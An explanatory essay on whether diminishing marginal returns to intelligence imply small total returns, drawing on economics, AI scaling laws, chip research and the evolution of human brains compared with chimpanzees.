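# Diminishing marginal returns and small total returns to intelligence

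## What do marginal, average and total returns to intelligence mean?

Returns to intelligence are the gains in power that come with gains in intelligence. Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence often turn on how large they are, since a machine far more intelligent than any person might or might not be far more powerful as well. Two claims come up again and again in these arguments:

- Intelligence has diminishing marginal returns. Each further unit of intelligence adds less power than the unit before it.
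- Intelligence has small total returns. A machine that went well beyond the human level would gain little power by doing so.

People use "diminishing returns to intelligence" to mean either that marginal returns diminish or that total returns are small, but the first claim does not establish the second. Each unit of intelligence can add less than the last while the total is still large, provided there are enough units. Someone deciding how cautious to be with advanced AI mostly needs to know how powerful a given machine would be compared with the people around it, which is a question about total returns.

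The economics writer Noah Smith ran the two close together in 2026 on his blog Noahpinion. He thought it possible that humans were already "hitting the point of diminishing returns" in individual cognitive ability, and that machines would never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. The remark about diminishing returns concerns the slope of a curve at the human level. The remark about dogs concerns the height of the curve a long way further on, and either could be true without the other. (He went on to argue that AI could bring huge productivity gains anyway, partly because its owners can run as many copies as they have computers for.)

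### Intelligence and power

Intelligence means the ability to learn, predict, plan and solve problems across many tasks. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar "loose cluster" of abilities and deliberately excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". If intelligence meant being good at achieving objectives, more intelligence would mean more power by definition, and it would make no sense to ask how much power intelligence brings.

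Carlsmith acknowledges that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, but thinks it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Putting these dimensions on a single scale is a simplification. It does little harm when comparing an ape with a human, or a human with a machine that is better at nearly everything, but it works much less well for two systems that are each strong where the other is weak.

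Power means the ability to bring about intended changes in the world, including against opposition. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes more from the authority and trust that lead other people to collaborate than from clever scheming. Its example is Donald Trump, who has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate. Two equally intelligent people can therefore differ enormously in power, so any curve from intelligence to power has to hold their other circumstances fixed. Intelligence could still bring a lot of power, since it may help people win authority and trust.

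### Water and diamonds

Economists worked out the difference between marginal and total using a much older example. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguished two meanings of "value", usefulness and purchasing power. He observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it will buy scarcely anything, while a diamond has scarcely any use but can be exchanged for a great quantity of other goods. Teachers now present this passage as a paradox, which Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook made a standard classroom example. But Michael V. White argued in 2002 that Smith never thought of it as a paradox, according to Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the Diamond-Water Paradox* (2013).

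The usual answer comes from the marginalists, economists of the late nineteenth century who based their theory of value on the worth of one more unit of a good. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons asks the reader to divide a day's food into ten equal parts. If the eater loses one part, he hardly suffers. If he loses a second, he feels the lack. Losing a third does him real injury, and further losses bring him close to starving. Jevons draws a rectangle for each part, with an area equal to the good that part does. The total utility of the food is the sum of the areas. The "final degree of utility" is the height of the curve formed by the tops of the rectangles, measured at its outer edge, where the next mouthful would go.

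A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, several gallons are useful for cooking and washing, and any more than that hardly matters. Most people have so much water that its final degree of utility is close to zero, while its total utility is almost infinite. Jevons thought that economists had generally failed to distinguish the two, and that this had caused "much perplexity". He also noticed that someone can know the final degree of utility without knowing the total, just as a very rich man may keep exact accounts of his income and spending without knowing accurately what he is worth.

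So something can be worth an enormous amount in total and almost nothing at the margin, and evidence that a little more intelligence adds little power cannot show that intelligence as a whole is weak. But the example also shows how a sceptic about AI could be right. A household with plenty of water would gain next to nothing from ten times as much. If intelligence were like water, humans could owe nearly all their power to it and a superhuman machine would still gain very little from having more. Jevons thought that the desire for "articles of taste, science, or curiosity", unlike the desire for water, had hardly any limit. We would need evidence beyond the analogy to know which of these intelligence resembles.

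### The three quantities

Let $P(x)$ be the power that goes with intelligence $x$, other circumstances being equal.

The **marginal return** at $x$ is $P'(x)$, the extra power per added unit of intelligence for a very small increase from $x$. It corresponds to Jevons's final degree of utility.

The **average return** over a range from $a$ to $b$ is the power gained divided by the length of the range:

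$$\frac{P(b)-P(a)}{b-a}$$

The **total return** over the same range is all the power gained, which equals the sum of the marginal returns along the way:

$$P(b)-P(a)=\int_a^b P'(x)\,dx$$

Returns diminish when $P'(x)$ falls as $x$ rises. This is a weak condition. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that if "diminishing" means only "decreasing", diminishing returns can be arbitrarily close to constant. For example, a marginal return that falls from 15 to 14.99 qualifies. When marginal returns diminish, total returns may level off below a ceiling or rise without limit.

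A total return to intelligence is measured over a specified range, such as from zero intelligence to the human level, from apes to humans, or from humans to some machine. Someone can consistently credit intelligence with human dominance of the planet and expect little from superhuman machines, because the first claim is about a range that ends at humans and the second is about a range that begins there. Even "above the human level" is incomplete, because the range could end at a machine slightly better than the best living scientist or at one vastly better.

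### An invented example

In a made-up example, an ape has intelligence $x=1$ and power 10, a human has intelligence $x=2$ and power 100, and each unit of intelligence beyond the human level adds 15 units of power.

| | Intelligence | Power | Total return above the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 1 | 10 | – |
| Human | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Modest machine | 4 | 130 | 30 |
| Extreme machine | 20 | 370 | 270 |

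The return per unit has dropped from 90, between ape and human, to 15, so returns have diminished steeply. Yet the extreme machine has gained 270 over the human, three times what the human gained over the ape, while the modest machine has gained only 30. Both machines have a marginal and average return of 15, but their totals differ ninefold because the extreme machine's range is nine times as long.

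In this example a machine needs to reach $x=8$ to be as far above humans in power as humans are above apes. If no machine could get past $x=4$, the sceptic would have a good case, but it would depend as much on the short range as on falling returns.

### Resources into intelligence, intelligence into power

"Returns" can also refer to two different stages. Developers turn resources such as computing power and research effort into intelligence, as evolution did with neurons, and whoever has the intelligence then turns it into power. Write $r$ for resources and $x(r)$ for the intelligence they produce. The extra power from a little more resource is then the product of two rates:

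$$\frac{dP}{dr}=P'(x)\cdot x'(r)$$

Either factor can shrink while the other holds steady. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new unit of intelligence takes ten times as much computing as the one before but still adds 15 to power. Returns to computing then fall steeply, while returns to intelligence don't diminish at all. A company paying for the computing would be right to complain of diminishing returns, but the complaint would be about the cost of reaching $x=20$, not about what a machine at $x=20$ could do.

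Many statements about diminishing returns concern the stage from resources to intelligence. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, concerns the returns on "cognitive investment", such as computing and human intellectual labour. The scaling laws of machine learning also concern this stage. They relate a model's errors at predicting text to its size and the resources used to train it. The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei favours, instead concerns the stage from intelligence to power.

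Some evidence covers both stages at once. A post on Princeton University's CITP Blog notes that computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, without fundamentally changing human existence. The post takes this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. That is a fair point about computing but weak evidence about intelligence. Most of that computing never went into anything that could learn or plan, so nobody can tell from the overall result how much power a given gain in intelligence would have brought.

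### The trouble with units

Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether its returns diminish depends partly on the scale one picks. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* illustrates this with predictive accuracy. A predictor that halves its errors at each step might go from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, with shrinking gains, while one that doubles its successes might go from 6.25% to 12.5% to 25%, with growing gains. One reply on the same page adds that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks like a tiny gain but lets a reasoner plan ten times as far ahead with the same final reliability.

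Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this last point out for AI models. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the whole, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The length of task it can finish with probability $s$ is then about

$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 90% accuracy per step, a task of about 7 steps has an even chance of success. At 99% the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. The second improvement in accuracy is a tenth the size of the first, but each multiplies the length by about ten. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are crude. When they had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a short dictionary, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more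 likely. Still, nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step, so a test of single steps would have shown little difference between them, while the larger models stayed accurate for many more steps.

Measures of general AI ability have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for placing models that took different tests on one numerical scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index of this general kind and describes its scale as arbitrary. It warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. One example is the "time horizon" measured by METR, another research organisation, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon,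 so steady progress on the index meant exponential growth in time horizons.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with a transformed axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. Its best example is a pair of successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If minutes were the true unit of capability, this single update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The relation between minutes and difficulty may also change as tasks get longer. The longest tasks now available take people about 30 hours, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds no prior reason why longer tasks should continue the pattern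 of the shorter ones.

Comparing the power held at two named levels avoids most of this problem. In the invented example, we could relabel the intelligence scale so that the ape stays at 1, the human moves to 10, and the machines move up with the human to 12 and 28. The climb from ape to human would then cover nine units and yield 10 power per unit, while every unit above the human level would still yield 15. Diminishing returns would become increasing returns, and the average over any range that includes the climb would change too. But the extreme machine would still have power 370 and the human would still have 100.

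Power has no natural unit either, so the figure of 270 for the difference between them would mean little outside a made-up example. But a given level of power is easier to specify than a given level of intelligence, because we can say what its holder can achieve and against whose opposition.

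## When do diminishing returns imply a small total?

The total return above the human level equals the average return over the range multiplied by the length of the range. Diminishing returns affect only the average. Suppose that human intelligence is $x=1$ and a machine has intelligence $x=b$. If marginal returns fall all the way from the human level to the machine's level, the average return must be lower than the marginal return at the human level. This puts an upper limit on the total:

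$$P(b)-P(1)<P'(1)\,(b-1)$$

The limit that diminishing returns place on the total gain can be very high. Suppose the human is at $x=1$, where one more unit of intelligence adds about one unit of power, and the machine is at $x=1000$. If returns diminish, the machine gains less than 999 units of power over the human, but that gain could be 900 units or 0.9.

Anyone who argues from diminishing returns to a small total needs another premise. They could argue that returns fall steeply, that the range is short because no machine will get far beyond people, or that power has a ceiling not far above the human level. They could also argue that the marginal return at the human level is already tiny, but then the total would be small even if returns diminished no further, unless the range is enormous.

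### Five curves

The table compares five invented curves, each of which gives power 1 at the human level. The numbers only show what is possible and aren't estimates.

| Curve | Formula | Marginal return at $x=1$ | Power at $x=10$ | Power at $x=100$ | Power at $x=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Logarithm | $1+\ln x$ | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Low ceiling | $2x/(1+x)$ | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
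| High ceiling | $1000x/(999+x)$ | 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| Straight line | $1+0.001(x-1)$ | 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.0 |

All the curves except the straight line have diminishing returns, and at $x=1000$ those four range from 2 to 500. The straight line's returns never diminish, but they are so small that it reaches only 2.

We couldn't identify the curve even from an exact measurement of the marginal return at the human level. The square root and the low ceiling both start with a marginal return of 0.5, but the square root reaches 32 while the low ceiling stops at 2. The logarithm and the high ceiling both start at about 1 and end at 8 and 500. Measuring slightly further up the curve helps in some cases. At $x=2$ the high ceiling already gives power 2.0 against the logarithm's 1.7, but the square root and the low ceiling are still close together, at 1.4 and 1.3.

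A ceiling implies a small total only if it is low. The square root has no ceiling, but it doesn't catch up with the high-ceiling curve until $x$ is about 998,000. Sceptics are surely right that physics must limit what any mind can do, but the total is small only if that limit is close to where humans already are.

Whether the total has a limit depends on how fast marginal returns fall. If the marginal return at $x$ is $1/x^k$, the total grows without limit when $k$ is 1 or less. When $k$ is greater than 1, the gain over the human level approaches a limit of $1/(k-1)$. The two cases can look similar even at large $x$. By $x=1000$, the gain is 6.9 with $k=1$ and 6.7 with $k=1.01$, although the gain with $k=1.01$ can never pass 100.

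Diminishing returns can therefore go with a large or a small total, and so can returns that don't diminish:

| | Large total by $x=1000$ | Small total by $x=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns diminish** | Square root (32), high ceiling (500) | Low ceiling (2.0) |
| **Returns don't diminish** | A straight line that gains 1 per unit (1,000) | A straight line that gains 0.001 per unit (2.0) |

Logarithmic returns could count as a large or small total, depending on the comparison. Eight times the power of a human is a lot for a machine trying to outdo one person, but not much for one trying to overpower everyone.

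### Walsh and Yampolskiy

Two computer scientists disagreed about this point in the debate over self-improving AI. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave six arguments against a technological singularity, which he defined as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that this exponential growth would occur.

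One of his arguments is that improvements may shrink. AI researchers often find plenty of easy gains at the start and then run into great difficulty. A machine might improve itself infinitely many times, Walsh wrote, and still have a limit to how intelligent it becomes. In his example each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so the machine never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. If it starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, its intelligence approaches

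$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=2$$

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, went through the six arguments one by one. He had earlier made much the same point about diminishing returns himself, but now he replied that many functions with diminishing returns go on growing without limit. His example was the harmonic series:

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots=\infty$$

He added that a machine might get better at finding improvements as it became more intelligent, in which case its returns might not diminish at all.

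Both men have their mathematics right, but neither series establishes how large the total is. Walsh's doubling depends on the size of the first gain as well as on the halving. When each gain is half the last, the gains add up to twice the first. If the first redesign made the machine ten times as intelligent, a gain of 9, the later gains would eventually bring it to 19 times its starting intelligence. Halving is also a very steep decline. If the machine first gained 1/2 and each later gain were 99% of the one before, it would end up 51 times as intelligent as it started.

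Yampolskiy's series passes Walsh's limit of 2 at the fourth term, then grows very slowly. After a million terms it is only at about 14. A machine that had added one term every second since the Big Bang would now be at about 41, and reaching 100 takes more than $10^{43}$ terms. The series whose gains shrink by 1% each round has a limit, but it passes 14 after about 30 rounds.

So whether a total has a limit doesn't determine whether it is large in practice. Walsh wrote only that the overall change "could be bounded", and he saw no reason to think that human intelligence is either close to the limit or far from it. His example works as an objection to the idea that self-improvement must run away. To show that a self-improving machine would stay near the human level, we would need evidence about the actual sizes of the gains. Even that would be evidence about how intelligent the machine became,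 not about how much power its intelligence brought.

### Research on computer chips

Sharply falling returns and large totals also occur together in real technologies, and computer chips and AI models are two well-measured cases. Both concern how effort turns into technology, not how intelligence turns into power, so we can't infer the shape of $P(x)$ from them. But they do show that inferring a small total from falling returns can be badly wrong.

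Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They defined research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they took the growth rate from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They divided the combined research spending of about 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired.

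By 2014 this number was 18 times as high as in 1971, yet the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling at the same rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Someone in 1971 could have correctly predicted that research productivity would fall, but would have been very wrong to conclude that chips had little room to improve.

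The returns here are measured in doublings per researcher. If we count transistors instead, the number added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold, because each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they define an idea as a proportional improvement for convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Whether returns to chip research diminished therefore depends on the measure we choose, but the total improvement in chips is the same either way.

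The industry had to keep hiring to achieve this gain. The same is true of the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Growth in total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) slowed by less than half. If the supply of researchers had run out early, the total gain would have been much smaller, even with the same diminishing returns. This is the earlier premise about a short range, applied to research instead of intelligence.

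### The scaling of AI models

AI developers also have to multiply their inputs to get each further gain. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each increase produced one perceptible leap. Ord remarks that in any other area of life we would hope for a perceptible improvement after putting in 70 times the resources.

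The scaling laws show the same pattern. According to the law that OpenAI published in 2020, halving a model's error at predicting text takes about a million times as much computing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a later law, called Chinchilla, and puts the figure at only about 90 times. Much of the difference arises because the million-fold figure is for the whole prediction error, while the 90-fold figure leaves out the part that no model could remove, since human text isn't fully predictable. Either way, each further halving of the error requires multiplying the computing by the same large factor again.

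Newer training methods haven't removed the problem. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, also scales "surprisingly poorly". Most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress can continue despite diminishing returns only if hardware, algorithms and computing systems keep doubling in efficiency. The chip industry likewise kept up its pace only by doing more and more research.

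On the blog Econlib in 2024, the economist Scott Sumner imagined someone who had fully absorbed ten good economics books and then read a hundred more. He doubted this person would end up knowing even twice as much economics, and he expected AI models to get similarly little from more data. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns in AI had diminished from the start, and that developers had used the known rate of decline to plan their models. He saw the same pattern in computing generally. Animating a browser icon now takes more computing than the Moon landings did, so the return per calculation has clearly fallen, yet computers matter far more to the world than they did then. Sumner concluded only that very advanced AI might take longer to arrive than its proponents thought, which is a claim about speed and not about how far AI could eventually go.

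*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on Gwern's website, suggests that "diminishing returns" in this debate means results worse than the known scaling laws predict. Finding such results would be more interesting than finding diminishing returns alone, because it would mean that the curve had become steeper or had reached a ceiling.

The gains so far add up to a lot on some measures. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps of their running-sum task a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer without reasoning in writing first. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, managed more than 2,100. (More computing during training accounts for only part of this difference.)

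Ord attributes the success of scaling, despite poor returns, to "a lot of headroom in compute". Early enthusiasts saw that a large company could afford models thousands of times bigger than any yet trained, and that the benefits might still justify the cost. He also notes that AI's effects on the world may scale much better with resources than technical measures of quality do.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, goes much further in *Three Observations* (2025). He claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If he were right, each additional unit of computing could add much less intelligence than the last and still add more value. But the scaling laws can't support this claim, since they only describe how well models perform, and Altman has an interest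 in investors believing it.

### Do diminishing returns let cheaper models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) concluded in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns to computing will eventually leave companies that outspend everyone else with little total advantage in capabilities. They compared a leading developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. In their model, the gap in prediction error between the two grows for a few years, peaks, and then shrinks towards zero.

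This conclusion depends on a limit to performance as well as on diminishing returns. Prediction error can't fall below a certain level, so both developers are approaching the same best possible score. Gundlach and colleagues recognised that their result might not hold everywhere. In competitive games, for example, very small differences in error might decide who wins.

A year later all three joined Fogelson and Brown to work out when the argument holds. They prove that if a measure of performance has a ceiling, the gap between the two developers always closes eventually. If the measure has no ceiling and grows in a reasonably regular way, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. Hardly anything useful grows that slowly. Squaring the amount of computing, say from $10^{25}$ operations to $10^{50}$, adds only 0.7 to the logarithm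 of its logarithm.

The gap between the two developers can look small or large depending on the measure. In the 2025 paper, the meek developer's effective computing grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. If these trends somehow lasted for 20 years, the removable part of the meek model's error would fall to about 1.4% of its starting level, and the leader's to about 0.03%. The difference between them would be small and still shrinking. But the leader would make about 50 times fewer errors and, by the simple formula from Sinha and colleagues, could complete tasks about 50 times as long.

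Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time. As the leading model and a weaker one both approach 100% accuracy over that interval, she will see less and less reason to pay for the leading one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. For him, the leading model's advantage keeps growing, although the models and the returns to computing are the same for both engineers.

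## What does the step from other apes to humans show?

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Humans now decide which forests stay standing, including those where chimpanzees live. No other known case combines such a large gain in intelligence with such a large gain in power, so people who expect a lot from superhuman machines often start from this one. How strongly it supports their view depends on how large the two gains were and whether the first caused the second.

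### Brains

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), puts the average number of neurons at 86 billion in humans and 28 billion in chimpanzees. Her group got the human figure by breaking brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting them. The chimpanzee figure is a prediction from brain size, which in primates is roughly proportional to the number of neurons.

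The gap looks somewhat smaller in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, found 3.7 billion neurons in half of one chimpanzee's cortex, so the whole cortex should have about 7.4 billion. Humans have about 16 billion, according to the 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although the averages it collects from three studies range from 10 to 21 billion.

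Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a "scaled-up primate brain" because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. She thinks the human advantage may come simply from having more neurons than any other animal. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that the reorganisation of the brain is at least as important as its growth. Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence across distantly related animals. Elephants have brains two to three times as heavy as ours. Ravens have far smaller brains than great apes but perform about as well, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

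A human has two to four times as much brain as a chimpanzee, depending on what we count, but nobody knows how to convert that into a ratio of intelligence.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Testing both species directly avoids the conversion. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations of human cognition. One is that larger brains make humans better at all kinds of thinking, in which case young children should beat apes at everything. The other, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans are born with special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and use these skills to pick up most of their other abilities. In that case, young children should beat apes at social tasks and be about level with them on the rest.

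The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children from a German city. The children were two and a half years old, so they could talk but hadn't started school. The chimpanzees were ten on average. Each participant worked through 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a noise to locate a reward. The social tasks included copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, following a person's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

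| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, though chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to get an out-of-reach reward (74% against 23%). Children did far better on the social tasks. The largest gap was in social learning, where participants watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it themselves.

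Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but they noted that the children also did better on the three causality tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. Humans might therefore be special in their grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The researchers also acknowledged that a different set of tests could have given different results.

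The tests may also be fairly insensitive to differences in ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes, despite having much smaller brains. The humans tested were also only toddlers. Adult humans can do many physical tasks that no chimpanzee can, and the tests don't measure how much of the progress from toddler to adult comes from other people's teaching and how much from a brain that is still growing. Human brains could therefore still be better than chimpanzee brains at physical reasoning, despite the tie on the physical tasks.

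### The gap in power

There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and all wild mammals 0.007 billion. Humans and their livestock therefore make up about 96% of mammal biomass.

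Neither figure measures power. By the same estimates, bacteria outweigh humans by more than a thousand to one, but they aren't more powerful than humans. The livestock are better evidence of human power than the people are, since those animals exist in such numbers only because humans wanted them to. On any reasonable measure, humans have vastly more power than chimpanzees. The survival of wild chimpanzees depends largely on what humans choose to do, and chimpanzees have no comparable influence over humans.

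The threefold gap in neurons and the 25,000-fold gap in population can't be used to calculate how much power extra intelligence brings. Neurons aren't units of intelligence, population isn't a unit of power, and the two species differ in much more than their brains.

### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, approached the question through evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so biologists generally assume that larger ones must bring benefits that make up for the cost, as *The lemur baseline*, a study of primate cognition, explains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used this assumption to work out what the growth of hominid brains implies about returns. (Hominids here are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.)

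An animal can use energy for its brain or for something else, such as its immune system. If a little extra energy would increase its fitness (roughly, the number of descendants it leaves) more in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system. This would continue until a little extra energy increased fitness about equally in either.

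The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. The animal could think as much as before and use the saved energy elsewhere, or it could think more. Yudkowsky compares the first option to someone whose rooms are already as bright as they like, who buys efficient bulbs and spends less on the same brightness. Likewise, if hominids could already outwit deer and gained nothing by outwitting them more thoroughly, their brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Their brains should also have shrunk if more thinking would have been useful but more neurons hardly produced any.

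Hominid brains instead grew roughly fourfold, and Yudkowsky thinks their algorithms improved along the way. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may buy so much more of it that they end up spending more. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains must have brought significantly more cognition, and more cognition significantly more fitness.

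### How slowly must returns fall for brains to grow?

Yudkowsky's conclusion is that returns weren't *sharply* diminishing, which leaves room for them to have diminished. A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose an animal spends energy $E$ on its brain and gets cognition $c=aE$, where $a$ is the brain's efficiency. Let the marginal fitness return to cognition be $1/c^k$, and let each unit of energy cost the same amount of fitness, $m$. Natural selection then pushes $E$ to the point where the last unit of energy only just pays for itself:

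$$\frac{a}{(aE)^k}=m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E=\left(\frac{a^{1-k}}{m}\right)^{1/k}$$

When efficiency rises, the brain's energy use rises if $k$ is less than 1, stays the same if $k$ equals 1, and falls if $k$ is greater than 1. For example, if efficiency doubles, energy use doubles when $k$ is 0.5 and falls by about 30% when $k$ is 2. So brains can grow despite diminishing returns if a 1% rise in cognition lowers the marginal return by less than 1%.

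Brain growth is evidence about returns only over the range of intelligence that hominids passed through, and $k$ could be higher beyond that range. So although total returns have no limit if $k$ stays at 1 or less, brain growth doesn't show that the total fitness return to intelligence is unlimited.

The argument has a weakness. Under the same formula, if energy becomes easier to get, so that $m$ falls, the brain grows whatever the value of $k$. There is good reason to think this happened. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. The 60 billion neurons that humans have gained since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would therefore need about 360 extra kilocalories a day, which she doubts great apes could get from their diet. Cooking makes food much quicker to eat and increases the energy people get from it, so she suggests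 that fire may have made the growth possible. If she is right, hominid brains could have grown even with steeply diminishing returns, and we can't say anything about the steepness without knowing how much $m$ fell.

Her explanation also weakens one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that better algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if scaling up an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have taken much less time than it did. But if a shortage of food limited brain size, scaling up could have been enough and still have taken millions of years. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* holds that the human brain got its size and structure mainly by extending the fast growth of the fetal brain into infancy, through changes to a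 few genetic regulators. That sounds like an easy change for evolution to make once there was enough food.

### Fitness is not power

Even if Yudkowsky is right about fitness, we can't conclude that intelligence brought hominids much power. Fitness depends on doing better than rivals, and the most important rivals are often members of the same species. Some versions of the social brain hypothesis, which *The lemur baseline* lists among the main explanations of primate brain size, hold that primates evolved larger brains to deal with competition and cooperation within their groups. If hominids mainly used their extra intelligence to outmanoeuvre each other, those with larger brains could have left more descendants in every generation without the group gaining any power over its surroundings.

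Conversely, someone whose discoveries give a whole civilisation more power may gain no fitness from them. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who had extraordinary abilities and only one child.

In *New report*, the post that announced his paper, Yudkowsky says that brain growth should count as evidence about marginal fitness returns, not as direct evidence about how intelligence scales with brain size. In the paper he admits that it "tells us very little quantitatively". He feels sure of only one amount: the step from early hominids to humans didn't take a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with better algorithms. This counts against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence must need an exponential increase in hardware, but that idea is about how much hardware intelligence needs, not what intelligence can do.

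Yudkowsky also doubts that the pattern continued to the present. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there has probably been no strong selection for larger brains recently. The size of the birth canal could explain this, but many people with unusually large heads had mothers who survived giving birth to them. He therefore thinks it plausible that the returns have levelled off, either in cognition from more neurons or in fitness from more cognition. His argument is least informative about the marginal return at the human level.

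### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual brainpower than to cumulative culture, the know-how that groups build up over generations and that no single person could have invented. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861 its stranded leaders starved beside Cooper Creek, where Aboriginal people had long lived well. The explorers were presumably about as intelligent as the local people, but they didn't know how to remove the poison from nardoo, a local fern they had plenty of.

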